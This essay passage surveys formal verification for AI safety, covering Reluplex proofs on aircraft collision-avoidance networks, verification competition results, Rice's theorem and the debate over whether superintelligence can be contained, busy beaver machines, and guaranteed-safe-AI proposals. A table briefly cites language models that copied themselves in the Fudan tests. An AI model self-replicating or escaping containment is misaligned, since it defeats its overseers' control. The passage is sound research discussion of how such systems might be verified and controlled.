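2. For each state on the list, add every state that could come next, given the robot's program and anything the door might do.
3. Repeat until no new states appear.
4. Look for a state in which the robot is on the stairs.

If there is none, the robot will never enter the stairs, however long it runs. This proof covers only the events that someone included in step 2. If a child can push the robot and nobody included that, the robot may still fall.

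The number of states grows very quickly with the size of the world.

| World | States | Time at a billion states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 squares, 1 crate, 1 door | 1,200 | about a microsecond |
| 10 × 10 squares, 3 crates, 5 doors | about 3 billion | 3 seconds |
| 100 × 100 squares, 10 crates, 20 doors | about 10⁵⁰ | about 3 × 10³³ years |

The largest of these is still only a warehouse floor with eleven things moving on it.

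A proof doesn't have to check every state individually. Suppose the stairs are in the last column, and the robot's program refuses every move into that column. If the robot starts outside the column, no single step can take it in, so no sequence of steps can. This short argument covers all 10⁵⁰ states. It depends on finding an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, rules out the accident, and stays true after every step.

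The invariant was easy to find because a programmer had written the rule into the program. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from thousands or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so a proof has to work from those numbers.

### Networks that help aircraft avoid collisions

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an approaching aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes and replace a table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, those tests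 could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 500,000 encounters.

Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we know which units pass on zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, which a computer can check quickly. But each unit can do either, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

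Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property. During the search, it temporarily allows some units to have values that break their rules, then corrects them one at a time. It considers a unit's two conditions separately only when corrections keep failing, which in practice happened for far fewer than 300 units. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the chosen range.

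| Situation | Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Held for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead | Never advises "clear of conflict" | Held for all 42 tested | 8 hours |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Advises "strong right" | Held for the one tested | 5 hours |
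| Large vertical separation | Never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one tested | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | Advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one tested | 11 hours |

The violation in the last row was useful because it confirmed a fault that simulations had suggested, and developers could retrain the network.

Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and experts later decided that this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. A proof of a badly chosen property would have been just as misleading, and no failure would have prompted anyone to investigate.

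Katz and colleagues also used rounded arithmetic for speed. They checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

### How large the verified networks are

Verification has improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The problems still include the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per property.

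| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 |
| Transformers for recognising images | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Largest image classifier in the competition | 138 million |
| Smallest language models that copied themselves in the Fudan tests | about 14 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion |

The smallest language model that copied itself is about 100 times the size of the largest network in the competition. It is more than 180,000 times the size of the competition's largest transformer, which is a fairer comparison because language models are built from transformers. The competition's transformers were also simplified to make them easier to verify.

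Besides size, another difficulty is that most problems in the competition concern *local* properties, such as whether a classifier gives the same answer when someone changes a particular photograph very slightly. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a different photograph of the sign. A few problems do cover every state in a bounded space, as the robot example did, but those networks control simple machines and have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

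In one set of language problems, a large model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around the numbers for known phrasings of that question. A new phrasing may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the large model that produced the numbers.

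The verifiers can also be wrong. The winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, the fourth-place program gave 94, and an unfinished program gave 955. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Why no general test for harm can exist

Faster verifiers will help, but no verifier could work for every program. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, a question known as the *halting problem*. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same is true of any question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. This result is known as *Rice's theorem*.

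Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and write a new one that does two things:

1. Run T, sealed off from the world.
2. If T stops, harm people.

The new program harms people exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

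To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They accept that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, but think that a superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted.

In their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) point out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers need to know about their particular program, and they can write it to be easy to analyse. CSER adds that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs.

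CSER is right about this, and the point is even stronger for weak systems, because many of them only ever do one fixed job. But the theorem can still apply to a weak system. Any coding agent that runs whatever program a user gives it meets the assumption about running arbitrary programs, however bad it is at writing its own. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar argument about unpredictability and limits it to systems that are "sufficiently expressive", which is a kind of threshold, though very simple programs can be above it.

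### Small programs that nobody can settle

A small program can also be extremely hard to analyse. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules. In the "busy beaver" problem, mathematicians look for the machine of a given size that starts on a blank tape and runs longest before stopping. To be sure of the answer, they have to determine which of the other machines never stop.

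In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 unresolved machines with five states (ten rules at most) as a sign of how hard such questions are. By 2024, an online group, mostly people without academic posts, had resolved them all. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer-checked proof that covers 181,385,789 machines. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. Most of the proof's methods work by finding an invariant, as in the robot example. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of which is nearly 7,000 lines long.

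With one more state, the problem may be hopeless. A six-state machine called Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly applies a rule. If the number x is even, it becomes 3x/2, and if it is odd, it becomes (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody has proved that this never happens, although a probabilistic estimate puts the chance that it does at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million.

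The estimated chance that Antihydra ever stops is so small that a sensible engineer would accept the risk even if it did something dangerous when it stopped, so the lack of a proof does not mean that a system is unsafe. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that such estimates depend on the probabilistic model used. A bad model can assign a 100% chance of stopping to a machine that provably never stops.

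Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, can be fully described in one line and has no intelligence by any measure, yet nobody has been able to prove whether it ever halts. An intelligence threshold low enough to exclude every capable AI would therefore still allow some programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to prove.

### Building only what can be proved

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems and build ones that are provable from the start. Developers would begin with a few components proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways proved to preserve it. The whole system would also have to stop after a limited number of steps.

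An ordinary neural network already stops, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. A 10-bit sensor has 1,024, but a black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 dots has about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to check. For larger inputs, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. A "judge" program examines each output as the network produces it and replaces any it rejects with one already known to be acceptable. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does.

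This proof works for a network of any size, but Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the judge, a program that correctly recognises unacceptable outputs. They say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. The proof also requires an acceptable output to fall back on. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a collision-avoidance system may have no safe advice to give.

Agents bring back the original difficulty. A program that keeps calling a language model until a job is finished may never stop, and a judge that approves each step separately may miss a harmful sequence. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. They suggest limits on the order of 2⁸⁰ rather than 2 to the power of a million, so that checking remains feasible. Even so, one computer checking a billion cases a second would take about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ cases.

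They state that stopping makes a system's properties possible to check but does not make the system safe. Knight Capital's faulty program did all its damage in 45 minutes, so a guarantee that it would stop within an hour would not have prevented any of it.

### From limited systems to powerful ones

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will keep to those outcomes in the modelled world. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a warehouse robot having less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of hitting a person. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and his Scientist AI could help to supply the model of the world.

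They argue that AI may soon be as critical to safety as power stations or aircraft, and should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to provide the guarantee for systems above certain thresholds of risk or capability. The programme therefore does not try to prove that systems below those thresholds are safe.

Steve Omohundro, another of its authors, had earlier proposed a "scaffolding" strategy, in which developers first build AI systems that are heavily restricted and provably safe, then use them to help design more powerful ones, with a new proof at each stage. The early proofs would show, for example, that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only the resources it has been given, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in approved ways. These properties can be stated without defining harm, and they would rule out self-replication and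 uncontrolled self-modification, two of the abilities that a human-level system is supposed to lack.

A major advantage of the plan is that a proof is much easier to check than to find. To trust the busy beaver result, a reader has to trust the checking program and understand a 121-line file that states the theorem. It does not matter who wrote the other tens of thousands of lines of the proof. A simple, trusted checker could likewise verify a proof from a powerful AI that nobody trusts.

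AI may also make proofs easier to find. The verifier that came second in the 2026 competition was written in two months, mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and gave no incorrect results. That is encouraging for Omohundro, who accepts many of the practical objections to formal verification but expects AI systems to become far better at mathematics.

### The model and the world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that a proof works on rules and symbols that someone has fully specified, and the real world does not come with such a specification. Better mathematics does not remove this objection. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Even if they did, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which people usually cannot collect. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the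 research group FAR AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the advances in biology that some of these proposals need to a thousand years of progress in the field.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a proof establishes that the chance of harm is at most ε if the model of the world is right, and let δ be the chance that the model is wrong. If we know nothing about what happens when it is wrong, the best we can say is

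P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in ten million and δ is 1%, the upper limit on the risk is about 1%, which is 100,000 times the figure in the proof. The actual risk may be far lower, because many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof cannot show that.

Defenders can reply that mathematical models are much more accurate inside a computer, where people designed the rules. This is why Omohundro's early properties, which concern hardware and resources, are more promising than any theorem about people or pathogens. But even these models can omit relevant details. In 2018, researchers revealed that many common processors leaked protected data through tiny differences in timing, which were generally left out of proofs about software.

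A proof shows only that a specified system has a specified property. Knight Capital could have proved that its new software never sent more orders than a customer had asked for. The proof would have been correct, but one of Knight's eight servers would still have run the old code. To rule out that failure, Knight would have needed a proof that covered all eight servers and how staff installed software on them.

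Proving that a system poses no societal risk requires an account of every realistic use of it, including its users and the other systems around it. Even for very simple programs, nobody may be able to give one. With learning switched off, a pair of Calvano's pricing programs has only 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and anyone with both programs' tables of numbers could quickly prove where prices would settle. But a real shop has only its own table, and its competitor will not share the other.
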